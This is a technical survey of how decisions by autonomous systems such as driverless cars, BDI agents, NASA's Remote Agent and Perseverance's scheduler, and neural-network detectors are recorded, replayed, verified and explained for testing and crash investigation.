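If a planner deletes the rejected options as soon as it picks one, an external instrument cannot read them. Porter and colleagues proposed in 2020 that developers build recording infrastructure into autonomous systems. Their arguments about reproducing failures and supervised trials imply that this infrastructure must keep the system's exact inputs and any choices it made but did not act on.

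The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends a similar approach, called cognitive instrumentation. Engineers embed tools that capture data in real time during testing and operation. The data can include sensor readings, the system's internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to a decision. Other software displays the results, for example by highlighting where the system is uncertain. Testers also experiment by changing the conditions and watching how the system responds.

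Recording decisions during tests is useful even when every test succeeds. Suppose testers send a dummy cyclist across a track at five light levels and the car brakes each time. The internal record might show the detector's confidence falling from 95% at dusk to 55% in near darkness, just above the cut-off. The testers would then know where to expect the first failure, which they couldn't have learned from the five passes alone.

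The guidebook suggests that embedded instruments let testers distinguish coding errors, inadequate algorithms, insufficient training data and faulty sensors. That seems optimistic if the instruments only record. Testers would probably still need an experiment, such as retraining the detector on more night-time images, to tell whether the algorithm is poor or was trained on too few of those images.

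The Department of Defense lists four costs of the method:

- It makes testing more complex and requires specialised tools and expertise.
- The volume of data may overwhelm the people who have to analyse it.
- The data may not make an AI component understandable, so testers may still need separate explanation tools.
- Developing the internal framework can take a lot of expensive engineering.

It gives no figures for any of them. It says that "resources are lacking" for cognitive instrumentation and refers readers to a 2019 survey of explainable AI instead. Its account of the method does not specify required fields, a sampling rate or a file format. A military programme that simply asked a contractor for cognitive instrumentation could therefore receive anything from a complete trace to a few extra debugging messages.

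In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka propose that every robot and autonomous system carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states. They call it "ethical" because its purpose is to help outside investigators establish how and why a robot caused an accident, so that people can decide who is responsible. In 2022, with van Maris and Salvini, they published a draft open standard for social robots, such as companion robots in care homes. The standard covers sensor data, actuator data and control decisions, for investigating near misses as well as accidents.

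### What the UN rules require

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules require a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). The UN notified governments of the regulation on 30 July, and it takes effect unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months (United Nations, 2026).

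A DSSAD holds two kinds of data, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary from a website that tracks vehicle regulation. One is a log of time-stamped events, including switching the automated feature on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, and fallback responses to situations the system cannot continue in. The other is time-series data, which are repeated readings, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information, taken around a trigger such as a collision.

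According to GlobalAutoRegs, visual images are mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. In the cyclist example, the images would start about four seconds before the car made the choice in the table. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the group that drafted the recording provisions agreed on a definition of "detected objects". With the images and this definition, an investigator can compare what the car listed with what was in front of it.

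Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, describes further requirements. The data must be protected against unauthorised access and manipulation, come in standard formats, and be retrievable through an electronic interface. Manufacturers must also supply the information needed to interpret it. This last requirement is important because an entry such as "object class 7" is useless to anyone who doesn't know what class 7 is.

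This is a large advance on UN Regulation No. 157, the 2020 rule for automated lane keeping. Its Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) records only events, with times accurate to within a second, in which a car at 54 km/h travels 15 metres. Such a log can usually show whether the person or the system was driving. If the system was switched on at 21:02 and nobody switched it off before the collision at 21:14, the system was driving. But the log gives almost no help in explaining why the car failed to brake.

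The industry has also drawn up voluntary lists. SAE International, an engineering standards body, published J3197, *Automated Driving System Data Logger*, in 2020, partly because a car with no human driver may be the only source of information about its collision. The standard defines a minimum set of data elements and a common format for recording events that cross a trigger threshold. In the same year, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, issued its own recommendations to help analysts work out what a driverless vehicle detected and how it responded.

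### The argument over planning

The UK Department for Transport commissioned the Transport Research Laboratory to help specify and justify the DSSAD's data elements, as TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* explains. The laboratory's advice is to record perception and requested actions but to leave out planning. In the example, that would keep the detected cyclist and the command to hold speed, and drop the prediction, the options and the reason. An investigator with that shorter record could still get some way:

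| What the record shows | What the investigator can infer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The images contain a cyclist, but the object list does not | Perception failed | Why the detector missed the cyclist |
| The list contains the cyclist, but the system requested no braking | The failure came after detection | Whether the prediction, the goals or the braking threshold was wrong |
| The system requested hard braking, but the car barely slowed | The brakes or their controller failed, or the road was slippery | Which of these it was |
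| The system detected the cyclist early but requested braking late | Something after detection caused the delay | Whether the prediction changed late or the planner waited |

The second and fourth rows are the important ones for decision-making, and the missing fields are the ones that would settle them. The investigator can divide 6 metres by 2.5 metres a second to get 2.4 seconds, so continuing would have looked safe to anyone who expected the cyclist to keep a steady speed. But the car's software may instead have predicted that the cyclist would stop short of the lane, or correctly predicted a collision and continued because of a badly set threshold. The shorter record would be identical in all three cases.

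There are still good reasons to leave planning out of a legal minimum. One manufacturer's planner may score hundreds of possible paths, another's may apply written rules, and a third car may have no separate planner, so a field that suits the first could be meaningless for the others. Sidley notes that the UN text avoids mandating any specific technology, and a compulsory planning format could push manufacturers toward one kind of design. Crash investigators also have to read records from every make of car, whereas a manufacturer's own engineers can keep a much fuller log.

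The International Telecommunication Union's safety data protocol for automated driving (ITU, 2022) is similarly external, focusing on the system's outputs, their outcomes and safety events. It defines the minimum data for analysing how road users interact over space and time, which is enough to show that a car passed too close to a cyclist.

Still, the regulators' original purpose is hard to meet without some planning data. *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021), a presentation by a co-chair of the UN group on recorders, describes the aim as collecting data that can establish the cause of any crash. A record showing only that the failure came after detection narrows down the cause but doesn't establish it. As a compromise, recorders could store the chosen option, the best rejected option and the predicted path of each nearby object wherever the software computes them, and manufacturers could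 mark the fields "not applicable" where it doesn't.

The question remains open at the UN. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan has proposed exploring explainability as a basis for finding root causes, possibly through amendments to the new regulation. It also reports that regulators have agreed to do further work on the DSSAD, with proposed amendments due by the end of October 2027 and a final milestone a year later. The laboratory's list is defensible as a minimum for crash investigators, but it is not detailed enough for testing because it merges two of the decision-making failures that testers most need to separate.

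### How much storage a record takes

Manufacturers and suppliers have objected to the amount of data required. In *Shaping the standard*, CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, welcomes the UN rules but questions whether the DSSAD's data requirements are proportionate. It warns that storing excessive or non-essential data would raise cloud storage costs, complicate vehicle designs and make compliance harder.

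How strong this objection is depends on the type of data. Take a record of 23 numerical fields, such as speed, steering angle and brake pressure, with 10 readings a second for 20 seconds. That makes 23 × 10 × 20 = 4,600 numbers, or about 18 kilobytes at four bytes each. Here is the same 20 seconds for other kinds of data, under simple assumptions:

| Data | Assumption | Storage for 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
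| Vehicle readings | 23 numbers, 10 times a second | 18 kilobytes |
| Planning options | 10 options with 5 scores each, 10 times a second | 40 kilobytes |
| Detected objects | 50 objects with 10 numbers each, 10 times a second | 400 kilobytes |
| Compressed video | One camera at 5 megabits a second | 12.5 megabytes |
| Uncompressed video | One full-HD colour camera, 30 images a second | 3.7 gigabytes |

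A single compressed video stream takes nearly 700 times as much space as the numerical record, and uncompressed video takes about 200,000 times as much. Storage space is therefore a reasonable argument against keeping raw camera data for long periods, but a poor one for leaving out planning data, which would add only a few tens of kilobytes per event in this example.

Even the UN's mandatory images need not take much space if the car keeps them only around a collision. At the rate in the table, 14 seconds of compressed video from one camera would fill less than 9 megabytes. The car needs more storage if it has many cameras or if triggers fire often.

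A related dispute concerns how often event data recorders, simpler devices that store a few seconds of motion data around a crash, should take readings. GlobalAutoRegs reports that UN negotiators chose 10 readings a second over 2 in March 2026, and that sampling rates were still in dispute in June. Regulators wanted the detail for reconstructing accidents, while industry objected to the burden of implementing it. At 15 metres a second, a vehicle travels 7.5 metres between readings at the lower rate and 1.5 metres at the higher one. For 23 fields, the higher rate adds only about 15 kilobytes over 20 seconds, so most of the burden probably lies in redesigning and testing the electronics.

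### Recording everything or waiting for a trigger

Recorders save space by holding recent data in temporary memory and continually overwriting the oldest part. The rules for event data recorders on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, call this step "capture". When an event such as a crash crosses a threshold, the recorder copies the memory to permanent storage. A DSSAD can therefore hold images from seven seconds before an unexpected collision.

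Choosing the trigger is difficult. A recorder triggered by hard braking will miss the cyclist case if the cyclist jumps clear, because the car's mistake was failing to brake. A trigger that depends on the car detecting danger has the same weakness, because the car did not recognise this situation as dangerous. The failures that most interest a tester can therefore be the most likely to disappear from memory half a minute later.

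In GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), manufacturers and suppliers argue that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash in a lorry or bus, and too sensitive a trigger for storing detailed data over several months. Every hard stop at a traffic light could fill space that a real collision might need. The companies prefer a trigger based on a detected collision, combined with another such as the deployment of restraints. UN negotiators have discussed recording near misses in the next phase of DSSAD work, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that they still need to clarify what counts as one.

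Continuous recording, as in the ethical black box, avoids the need to choose a trigger. The 23 numerical fields would take about 26 megabytes in an eight-hour day, while one compressed camera stream would take 18 gigabytes and eight cameras 144 gigabytes. A test fleet could sensibly keep a continuous record of the numbers, object lists and choices, and keep raw images for a few days so that testers can go back to any moment that looks odd. A privately owned car might keep only the images recorded around a trigger.

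Permanent storage also has to survive the event. A crash can start a battery fire or cut the power before the recorder finishes copying. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group agreed on wording for power and communication failures in February 2026 but left fire-resistant storage unresolved.

### Replaying a decision

Engineers can use a complete record for deterministic replay. They load the same software and settings, restore the software's starting state and feed it the recorded inputs in the original order. If the replay is exact, the software makes the same choice again, and engineers can inspect any intermediate value, including values that were never recorded.

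Replay also helps engineers establish causes, because they can change one thing and see whether the decision changes. They might lower the cyclist car's braking threshold from 10% to 3% and find that the car now brakes, or they might keep the threshold and correct the predicted path. Each rerun tests an explanation that engineers could only infer from the original log.

Exact replay is difficult because modern software runs many processes at once. If two processes update the object list at about the same time, their order can differ from run to run, so the recorder has to store that order. The replay must also use the same random seed. Arithmetic can vary too, because computers round after each step. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, which may change a detector's output if its score is near the cut-off.

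*Engineering Record and Replay for Deployability* (O'Callahan and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a recorder for ordinary Linux programs. It runs a program's threads one at a time, so there is only one order to record. Most of the test programs took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long to run while being recorded, and a software build that normally uses many processor cores took nearly eight times as long. Such delays are acceptable when a programmer is debugging but not in a moving car, so robot developers more often record the messages that pass between components and rerun the components later.

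Most video compression discards detail that people would hardly notice, so the replayed image differs slightly from the one the detector received. On replay, the detector might report the cyclist with 52% confidence when the original figure was 48%, and engineers could wrongly conclude that perception had worked. Storing the original confidence figures lets them catch the mismatch.

The replay also becomes unreliable after the car makes a different choice. As soon as the replayed car brakes, the recorded images no longer match its position, because they come from a car that kept going. Engineers can trust the first changed command, but they need a simulator to find out whether braking would have prevented the collision.

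### Detecting changes to the record

A record that might embarrass its owner needs protection against later editing. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash function turns data of any length into a short number, and changing one character of the data gives a completely different number. The recorder calculates a hash for each entry from the entry's contents and the previous hash:

- hash 1 = H(entry 1)
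- hash 2 = H(entry 2, hash 1)
- hash 3 = H(entry 3, hash 2), and so on.

If someone deletes the cyclist from entry 2, the entry's hash changes and is no longer consistent with hash 3. A checker who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

A forger with full access could also recalculate every later hash, or cut off the end of the record. The car can guard against this by regularly sending its latest hash to someone independent, such as a regulator or insurer, because a forged chain would not match the hashes already sent. Sending a typical 32-byte hash every minute takes about 46 kilobytes a day and doesn't reveal where the car went.

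Schneier and Kelsey describe a further protection in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). The recorder authenticates each entry with a secret key, derives the next key from that key by a one-way calculation, and then deletes the old key. An intruder who takes over the recorder at 21:15 obtains only the current key and cannot use it to recover the earlier key needed to forge the entry from 21:14.

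These measures don't ensure that the record is true. If the detector labels the cyclist as a plastic bag, the chain will preserve that label. The chain also can't show that an entry is missing if the software never wrote it, although numbering the camera frames and choices at their source helps to expose gaps.

### How recording changes the system

Recording takes processor time, memory and network capacity from the observed system. The Department of Defense warns that observing a running system usually adds some overhead, and advises keeping this overhead small, particularly when the monitoring software stays in the system after testing. It gives no figures for the overhead.

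The best measurements of the delay that recording adds come from robotics. *ros2_tracing* (Bédard, Lütkebohle and Dagenais, 2022) tests a tracing tool for ROS 2, widely used software for passing messages between a robot's components. With all the tool's ROS 2 instrumentation switched on, messages took on average 0.0033 milliseconds longer to arrive. A car travelling at 15 metres a second moves about 0.05 millimetres in that time.

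That figure is for a trace of when components ran and messages passed, without the contents of camera images. Copying the images adds more overhead. An uncompressed full-HD image is about 6 megabytes, and a drive that writes 500 megabytes a second needs about 12 milliseconds to store it. If the planner has to wait for the drive, it loses about an eighth of a 100-millisecond cycle. Engineers usually avoid this by placing the data in memory and having a separate low-priority process write it to the drive. Testers of a system with strict deadlines also need to measure the worst-case delays, because occasional long ones may barely change the average.

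Even a tiny delay from logging can change a system's behaviour if it alters the order of events. Engineers call this the probe effect. Suppose the prediction software sometimes reads the object list a fraction of a millisecond before the detector adds the cyclist. A logging step that slightly delays the prediction gives the detector time to finish, so the fault disappears during testing. It returns when the developer removes the recorder to save money. This is an example of Freedman's warning about examining a modified component, and the simplest solution is to leave the recorder in place and test the system exactly as people will use it.

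## How are choices traced when they follow written rules or plans?

When a system follows written rules, its software can log which rule produced each action and which facts made the rule apply. Engineers can also search the rules for unwanted choices before the system runs. Neither method shows whether the facts were true, and both become harder as the number of rules grows.

### Beliefs, goals and plans

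Many rule-following systems use the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent design. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) describe beliefs as the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, desires as its long-term goals, and intentions as the goals it is currently pursuing. A belief is just a stored statement, such as "safe", that the software adds or deletes as sensor reports come in. The programmer writes plans, each consisting of a trigger, a guard (conditions that must hold) and a list of actions.

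One of their agents is a cruise control that starts with the goal of reaching the speed limit. It holds the belief "safe" while the car is far enough behind the one in front. Its main plans are roughly these:

- To reach the speed limit, accelerate if "safe" holds and the driver is pressing neither pedal. Otherwise wait.
- When "safe" disappears, brake, unless the driver is already braking.
- When the driver presses the accelerator, accelerate if "safe" holds and the driver is not also braking.

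In this invented trace, the car in front slows down and then speeds up again:

| Time | Change in beliefs | Goal | Plan | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | "Safe" added | Reach speed limit | Accelerate if safe and no pedal pressed | Accelerate |
| 4 s | "Safe" deleted | None needed | Brake when "safe" disappears | Brake |
| 5 s | None | Reach speed limit | Wait until acceleration is possible | None |
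| 9 s | "Safe" added | Reach speed limit | Accelerate if safe and no pedal pressed | Accelerate |

The second row shows that the car braked at 4 seconds because the belief "safe" disappeared and the driver wasn't braking. The row has no goal because the change in belief triggers this plan directly. The programmer intended the plan to avoid a crash, but the program doesn't record that purpose.

The trace has no entry for an action that never happened. To explain why the car did not accelerate at 5 seconds, the software finds every plan that contains "accelerate" and compares the plan's trigger and guard with the car's beliefs at that moment. The plan for reaching the speed limit failed only because "safe" was missing. The plan for obeying the driver lacked both "safe" and its trigger, since nobody had pressed the accelerator. So the car did not accelerate because "safe" was missing, and it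 would have accelerated if "safe" had been present. The software can answer such questions only if the trace contains enough to rebuild the full set of beliefs at any moment. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review, describes logs of this kind, which keep all the agent's earlier beliefs and goals as well as its actions.

The reason for a choice can matter legally. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) compares a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit stored with one that speeds because its software has calculated that speeding is the best way to avoid an accident. A speed camera would record the same offence for both, but a trace would show that the first car had a false belief about the limit, while the second had a true belief and the goal of avoiding an accident.

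### Choosing between several options

Agents often have several workable plans, and then the question is why they used one instead of another. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses the example of an agent that wants coffee. It can use the kitchen, which requires a staff card (its own or a colleague's), go to the office of a colleague called Ann if she is in, or pay at a shop. It picks up its own card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

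- The agent was trying to get kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

The answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" keeps only two parts of the full answer: the agent had its own card, and it preferred to use it. Winikoff's algorithm arranges the goals and actions in a tree and removes most of what the two options share. On 1,000 randomly generated trees, the median length of these "instead of" answers stayed roughly constant once full answers had more than ten parts.

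The preferences in these answers deserve some caution because the basic algorithm reports one whenever the agent passed over an available option, whatever the reason. If the software chose its own card only because that option came first on its list, saying "it preferred its own card" would be misleading. The beliefs and actions come directly from the run, but the preference is an inference unless the programmer has recorded what the agent values and the software uses those values to choose.

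Winikoff also tested the explanations on 104 people, using a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. People who received "instead of" answers trusted the systems more than people who received full answers. For the robot, the median scores were 3.5 and 3.0 on a five-point scale. But neither kind of answer clearly increased trust compared with no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people given full answers were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none. These results are useful to designers of consumer products, but an explanation that lowers trust may still help testers, who need to find faults.

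### Checking every choice in advance

A trace covers only one run. In model checking, a program works through every state that the agent's code can reach and looks for a violation of some stated property. Dennis and colleagues checked their cruise control for this one:

□(accelerate → believes safe)

The square means "at every moment", so the formula requires that "safe" be among the agent's beliefs whenever it accelerates.

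The model checker gives the agent every combination of the four beliefs that can arrive from outside, without simulating a road. These beliefs are safe, at the speed limit, driver accelerating and driver braking. Each can be present or absent, which makes 16 combinations, and the checker explores what happens as one combination follows another. It includes a driver pressing both pedals, because a faulty sensor could report that. Dennis and colleagues proved that the property holds in every case.

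Such a proof shows that this model never violates this property, which road testing cannot show. Three million trials without a failure would still leave a possible failure rate of one in a million. However, the proof covers only what the agent does with its beliefs. If the radar misses a stationary lorry and the software stores "safe", the car can accelerate into the lorry without violating the property.

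To conclude that the car accelerates only when it really is safe, someone must also show that "safe" is true whenever the agent believes it. Dennis and colleagues assume that the software calculates "safe" correctly. They take the formula for a safe distance from earlier work that proved it prevents collisions, but that proof doesn't guarantee that the radar measures the distance correctly. In the cyclist example, model checking could rule out many faults in selection but none in the detector.

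The method can also find mistakes that testing misses. Dennis and colleagues had already tested software for satellites flying in formation, both in simulation and on physical test equipment, before they applied the model checker. The checker exposed cases in which information changed unusually fast, such as a thruster breaking again just after the agent had repaired it. The researchers added new plans for these cases.

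The number of states and the time needed for a check rise quickly with the number of things that can go wrong. With no thruster failures, one satellite check involved 33 states and took 10 seconds. A check in which any of three thrusters could break involved 16,609 states and took 1 hour 19 minutes. For a more demanding property, the check had to be limited to failures of a single thruster. The checks also treated reasoning as taking no time, so inputs could change only when the agent acted. They therefore don't cover a sensor report that arrives while the agent is reasoning.

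### A deadlock in deep space

Timing of this kind caused the main failure of NASA's Remote Agent, which took control of the Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999. Operators gave the agent goals, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, a program called the executive carried it out, and a third component diagnosed hardware faults.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues used a model checker on part of the executive in 1997. They spent about 12 person-weeks condensing some 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model, which the checker could search in at most 20 seconds. The checker led them to five errors. Four arose when processes running at the same time interrupted each other at a bad moment, and the fifth only wasted time by running some code twice. The developers acknowledged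 that testing would probably not have found these errors.

The flight experiment began on 17 May 1999. The next morning, the Remote Agent failed to switch off the ion engine on schedule. Two tasks in the executive were each waiting for the other:

1. Task A checked whether a certain signal had arrived since it last looked, and found that it had not.
2. Before task A could go to sleep, task B sent the signal.
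3. Task A went to sleep waiting for a signal that had already come.
4. Task B waited for a reply that only task A could send.

Havelund and colleagues had found the same pattern in 1997, in a different part of the executive. In both cases, the remedy was to prevent any interruption between the check and going to sleep. But the 1997 analysis ended before programmers wrote the code that failed in flight, and nobody model-checked that code, because the analysis was meant to evaluate the technique rather than approve the whole system. McHale, a journalist, quotes a Remote Agent team member as saying that about 3,000 runs on Earth had never produced the fault.

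The team diagnosed the failure within a day, largely from the records the software sent to Earth. These included each planning event, the start of each plan step and the messages between components. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, explain that the records immediately ruled out a crash of the whole program, a deliberate decision to abandon the plan and the loss of a single command. The executive had stopped carrying out the plan. Operators then used low-level commands to get more information, and by late Tuesday afternoon they had traced the fault to the missing protection in the code.

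A trace of goals and beliefs alone would not have revealed the fault, because the plan was sound and the fault was in the system that executed it. The last entry in the trace would have looked sensible. To find a fault like this, engineers also need to know which process is waiting for which signal.

A separate NASA group then tried to find the fault without help from the flight team. Between Friday and Sunday, some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, while others turned the key part into a small model, in which the model checker found the deadlock. This was impressive, although the group already knew that the fault involved communication between the planner and the executive, and members recognised the pattern from 1997.

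The flight team wrote a repair but did not send it, because they had too little time to test it and thought the fault was unlikely to recur in a short run. On Friday, the unrepaired software completed the remaining objectives in a six-hour experiment. During the run, a message about the engine's state was lost, which made the Remote Agent's estimate of that state wrong. The wrong estimate was harmless, but a proof about the agent's choices does not rule out errors of this kind.

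### Asking a Mars scheduler "why not?"

Operators of NASA's Perseverance rover have to find out why a scheduler left an activity out. In *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020) describe Crosscheck, a tool they designed for this before the rover landed. Scientists submit activities, such as driving or taking a photograph, with rules about timing, equipment and energy. The scheduler places the activities in order of priority and never moves one once it has placed it. It leaves out any activity for which no suitable time remains.

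Crosscheck first finds the point at which the activity stopped fitting in the schedule. If the 40th activity doesn't fit, for example, the tool reruns the scheduler with only about half of the higher-priority activities. If the 40th activity now fits, the obstacle must be among those left out, so the tool tries again with more of them. If it still doesn't fit, the tool tries again with fewer. Halving the range each time takes about six reruns instead of up to 40.

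The tool then looks for the smallest sets of rules that conflict. Suppose a photograph of a drill hole must start between 10:00 and 12:00 but also after the drilling, which finishes at 13:00. Each rule leaves some possible times, but no time satisfies both. Crosscheck tests single rules, then pairs, then groups of three. It stops at the first size that produces a conflict and reports every conflict of that size, so it may list two conflicting pairs for one activity. The operator can then extend the time window or move the drilling. In realistic plans, Agrawal and colleagues never needed to look beyond groups of three.

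Energy shortages are harder to trace to a single activity, because everything the rover has done since its battery was last full contributes to them. For these shortages, Crosscheck lists the activities that used the most energy, so an operator can see where to look for savings first. In one example, warming up the driving system had used about 232 watt-hours and warming up the arm about 162, while the next item had used 19.

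In weekly trials, operators could usually tell from Crosscheck's notes what to change, although some of the scheduling terms were unfamiliar. Agrawal and colleagues do not report how often the operators were right or how much time they saved. Crosscheck reruns the actual scheduler, so its account of where an activity stopped fitting comes from the same rules that rejected the activity, which is a good reason to trust its explanations.

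Since October 2023, an onboard planner has been revising the rover's schedule during the day. Parjan and Gaines (2024), in *In OBP We Trust*, explain that it also places activities without reconsidering earlier ones, which saves computing time but can produce a worse schedule. This simplification also makes refusals easier to explain, because there are no abandoned alternative schedules to search through.

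The planner revises its schedule about 16 times a day, according to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026). A photograph may therefore be missing because of a schedule that lasted only an hour or two. Slides from JPL (2025), the NASA laboratory that operates the rover, list several triggers for a revision, including the rover waking up and an activity failing or finishing early or late. To explain the missing photograph, operators need to know what triggered the revision and what battery charge and temperature the planner estimated at that moment.

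### Monitoring a run against a rule

A runtime monitor is a small program that checks a trace as the system produces it. Suppose the cruise control must obey this rule: whenever "safe" disappears, brake within 0.5 seconds. The monitor starts a timer at each disappearance and waits for a brake command:

| Time | Event in the trace | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 s | "Safe" deleted | Pending until 4.5 s |
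| 4.1 s | Brake | Satisfied |
| 9.0 s | "Safe" added | Nothing pending |
| 20.0 s | "Safe" deleted | Pending until 20.5 s |
| 20.5 s | No brake command yet | Violated |
| 20.8 s | Brake | Too late |

A monitor can detect that a required event is missing only if the rule sets a deadline. One of the rules that Havelund and colleagues model-checked in 1997 required that tasks "eventually" be notified of certain problems. A model checker can test such a rule because it examines every way the run could continue. A monitor checks only what has happened so far, so it could never report this rule as broken, because the message might still arrive later.

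Monitors cover far fewer cases than model checkers, but they check the real system, including its sensors and delays. On a test track, a monitor can also test the assumption that the cruise control proof leaves untested, by comparing the belief "safe" with an independent measurement of the distance to the car in front.

However, missing records can cause a monitor to give wrong results. One of the Remote Agent team's displays marked each step of the plan as future, running, completed or overdue. It could not handle gaps in the data from the probe, and Bernard and colleagues report that it produced some wrong conclusions during the flight. Another of the team's displays detected such gaps from the packet numbers. A monitor could do the same and report "unknown" instead of "violated".

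### Too many rules to understand

A careful reader can check the cruise control's few plans in minutes. But an agent with 20 beliefs that can each be true or false has about a million possible combinations of beliefs. A plan that looks sensible on its own may behave badly in some of them, and someone who reads every line could still miss the problem.

The Remote Agent's planner had this problem. Engineers could read the explicit description of the spacecraft that it used, but Bernard and colleagues found that parts of the description interacted in unexpected ways, sometimes because the people who wrote them had made conflicting assumptions without writing them down. In one case, whether the planner could find a plan in time depended on the combination of three durations: how long the engine took to start, the time left until the next navigation photographs and how long the probe took to turn.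 The automatically generated tests covered only pairs of such values, so they could not reliably detect the problem.

Being able to read the description still helped engineers choose what to test. The planner might have had to make a new plan at any of 172,800 moments during the two-day experiment, far too many to test. Engineers used their knowledge of the description to identify 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, then tested 88 cases at, near or between those moments and found two more bugs.

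Repairs were harder because even a small change to the description required laborious analysis and retesting to make sure it did not cause problems elsewhere. In some cases, the team left the description unchanged and prohibited the situations that would have required the repair.

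## How are choices traced when a neural network makes them?

A neural network has no written rules to look up, so testers must experiment to find out which information its choices depend on. They can change the input and watch the output, read the numbers inside the network, or overwrite those numbers. Reading the numbers shows only what accompanies a choice, so testers have to change the input or the numbers to show what caused it. Some recent driving networks also write a sentence explaining each manoeuvre, but experiments from 2026 found that the sentence often doesn't match the path the car plans. In some models, the sentence's meaning has almost no influence on the path.

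### A detector that may only react to red

Porter and colleagues set out a procedure in which testers obtain a model of how the system makes decisions, evaluate whether that way of deciding could work, and then verify, validate and accredit the model. Suppose a car's stop-sign detector finds 99% of the signs in ordinary photographs, but an engineer suspects that it reacts to red rather than to stop signs. Nearly every stop sign in the photographs is red, so the detector would get the same score either way.

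To obtain a model, testers need images in which colour and shape vary separately. They could edit 200 photographs so that each exists in four versions (the results here are invented):

| Version of the sign | Prediction if red matters | Prediction if shape matters | Prediction if it needs both | Actual detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red octagon | Detects | Detects | Detects | 99% |
| Red circle | Detects | Misses | Misses | 91% |
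| Grey octagon | Misses | Detects | Misses | 12% |
| Grey circle | Misses | Misses | Misses | 1% |

Removing the red lowers the detection rate by 87 points for octagons and 90 for circles. Changing the octagon to a circle lowers it by only 8 points for red signs and 11 for grey ones. The engineer was right that the detector relies mainly on red, though shape also has a small effect.

Before spending money on further tests, the team should ask whether this way of deciding could work on real roads. It could not, because the car would brake for red advertisements and drive past sun-faded stop signs. Porter and colleagues give the similar example of a car that finds the edge of the road by its painted lines and so will fail on a dirt road. They recommend this early evaluation because showing that a design will fail takes much less evidence than showing that it will succeed.

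Suppose the developers retrain the detector, and it now finds 95% of grey octagons and reacts to only 3% of red circles. The new decision model is "reacts to octagons". Testers verify it by writing down predictions for new cases before running those cases. If the decision model is right, the detector will wrongly report an octagonal shop sign. If the detector ignores the sign, the decision model is wrong, and the detector may be using the lettering. Testers also have to rule out causes such as a dirty lens, because a miss caused by dirt is not evidence against the decision model.

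Validation repeats the comparison in realistic conditions, usually in simulation first and then on a track with real signs and the car's own camera. Porter and colleagues point out that simulation involves a circular problem, because testers can't confirm that a simulator reproduces everything that affects the network's choices until they know what affects them. Recorded footage avoids this problem for a detector, but not for a system that chooses its own view, such as a drone that flies closer to an unclear object. Accreditation is the formal decision that the model is good enough for a stated use, such as predicting the detector's behaviour in daylight.

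Anyone who can feed images to the detector can run the colour and shape test. Most other methods need access to the network itself, which testers may not get. Porter and colleagues report that the military programmes they had encountered refused to share information about how their systems made decisions or to let testers instrument them.

### Reading the numbers and changing them

Testers have five main techniques for finding out what a network uses:

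| Technique | What testers record | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Readable interface | The message one module passes to the next | What the next module received, and its effect if testers alter it |
| Saliency map | How strongly each pixel affects the output | The effect of tiny changes to one image |
| Probe | How well a layer's numbers predict a label such as "cyclist" | Correlation |
| Counterfactual input | The output before and after one change to the scene | That the change caused the difference, but not by what route |
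| Internal intervention | The output before and after testers overwrite some internal numbers | That those numbers affect the choice |

Porter and colleagues give the example of a vision system made of several small networks with readable interfaces between them. The first network turns pixels into edges, and the next ones turn edges into corners, corners into shapes and shapes into objects. Nobody can read the networks' internals, but the messages between them have a clear meaning, so testers can give the shape network a perfect set of corners for an octagon and check its output. Once each network works alone, they test two together, then three, because small errors can build up along the chain. The method is weaker if the designers have added a second route, for example by giving the planner raw image features as well as the object list, because a correct list then doesn't prove that the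 planner used it.

To make a saliency map, software calculates how much the "stop sign" score would change if each pixel in an image changed very slightly (the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel), then highlights the pixels with the largest values. For the suspect detector, the map would probably highlight the sign whether the network relied on its colour or its shape. A saliency map can show where the important pixels are, but testers often need to know which of their properties matter.

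Some saliency maps do not show which parts of an image a network relied on. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and made the maps again. A map that explains what a network has learned should change when those weights are randomized. Maps from plain derivatives did change, but those from a popular method called guided backpropagation stayed much the same, because they mostly traced edges in the image. Such a map can look convincing simply because it outlines the objects. Passing the check is only weak evidence that a map explains a network's decision, since it shows only that the map depends on the network's weights.

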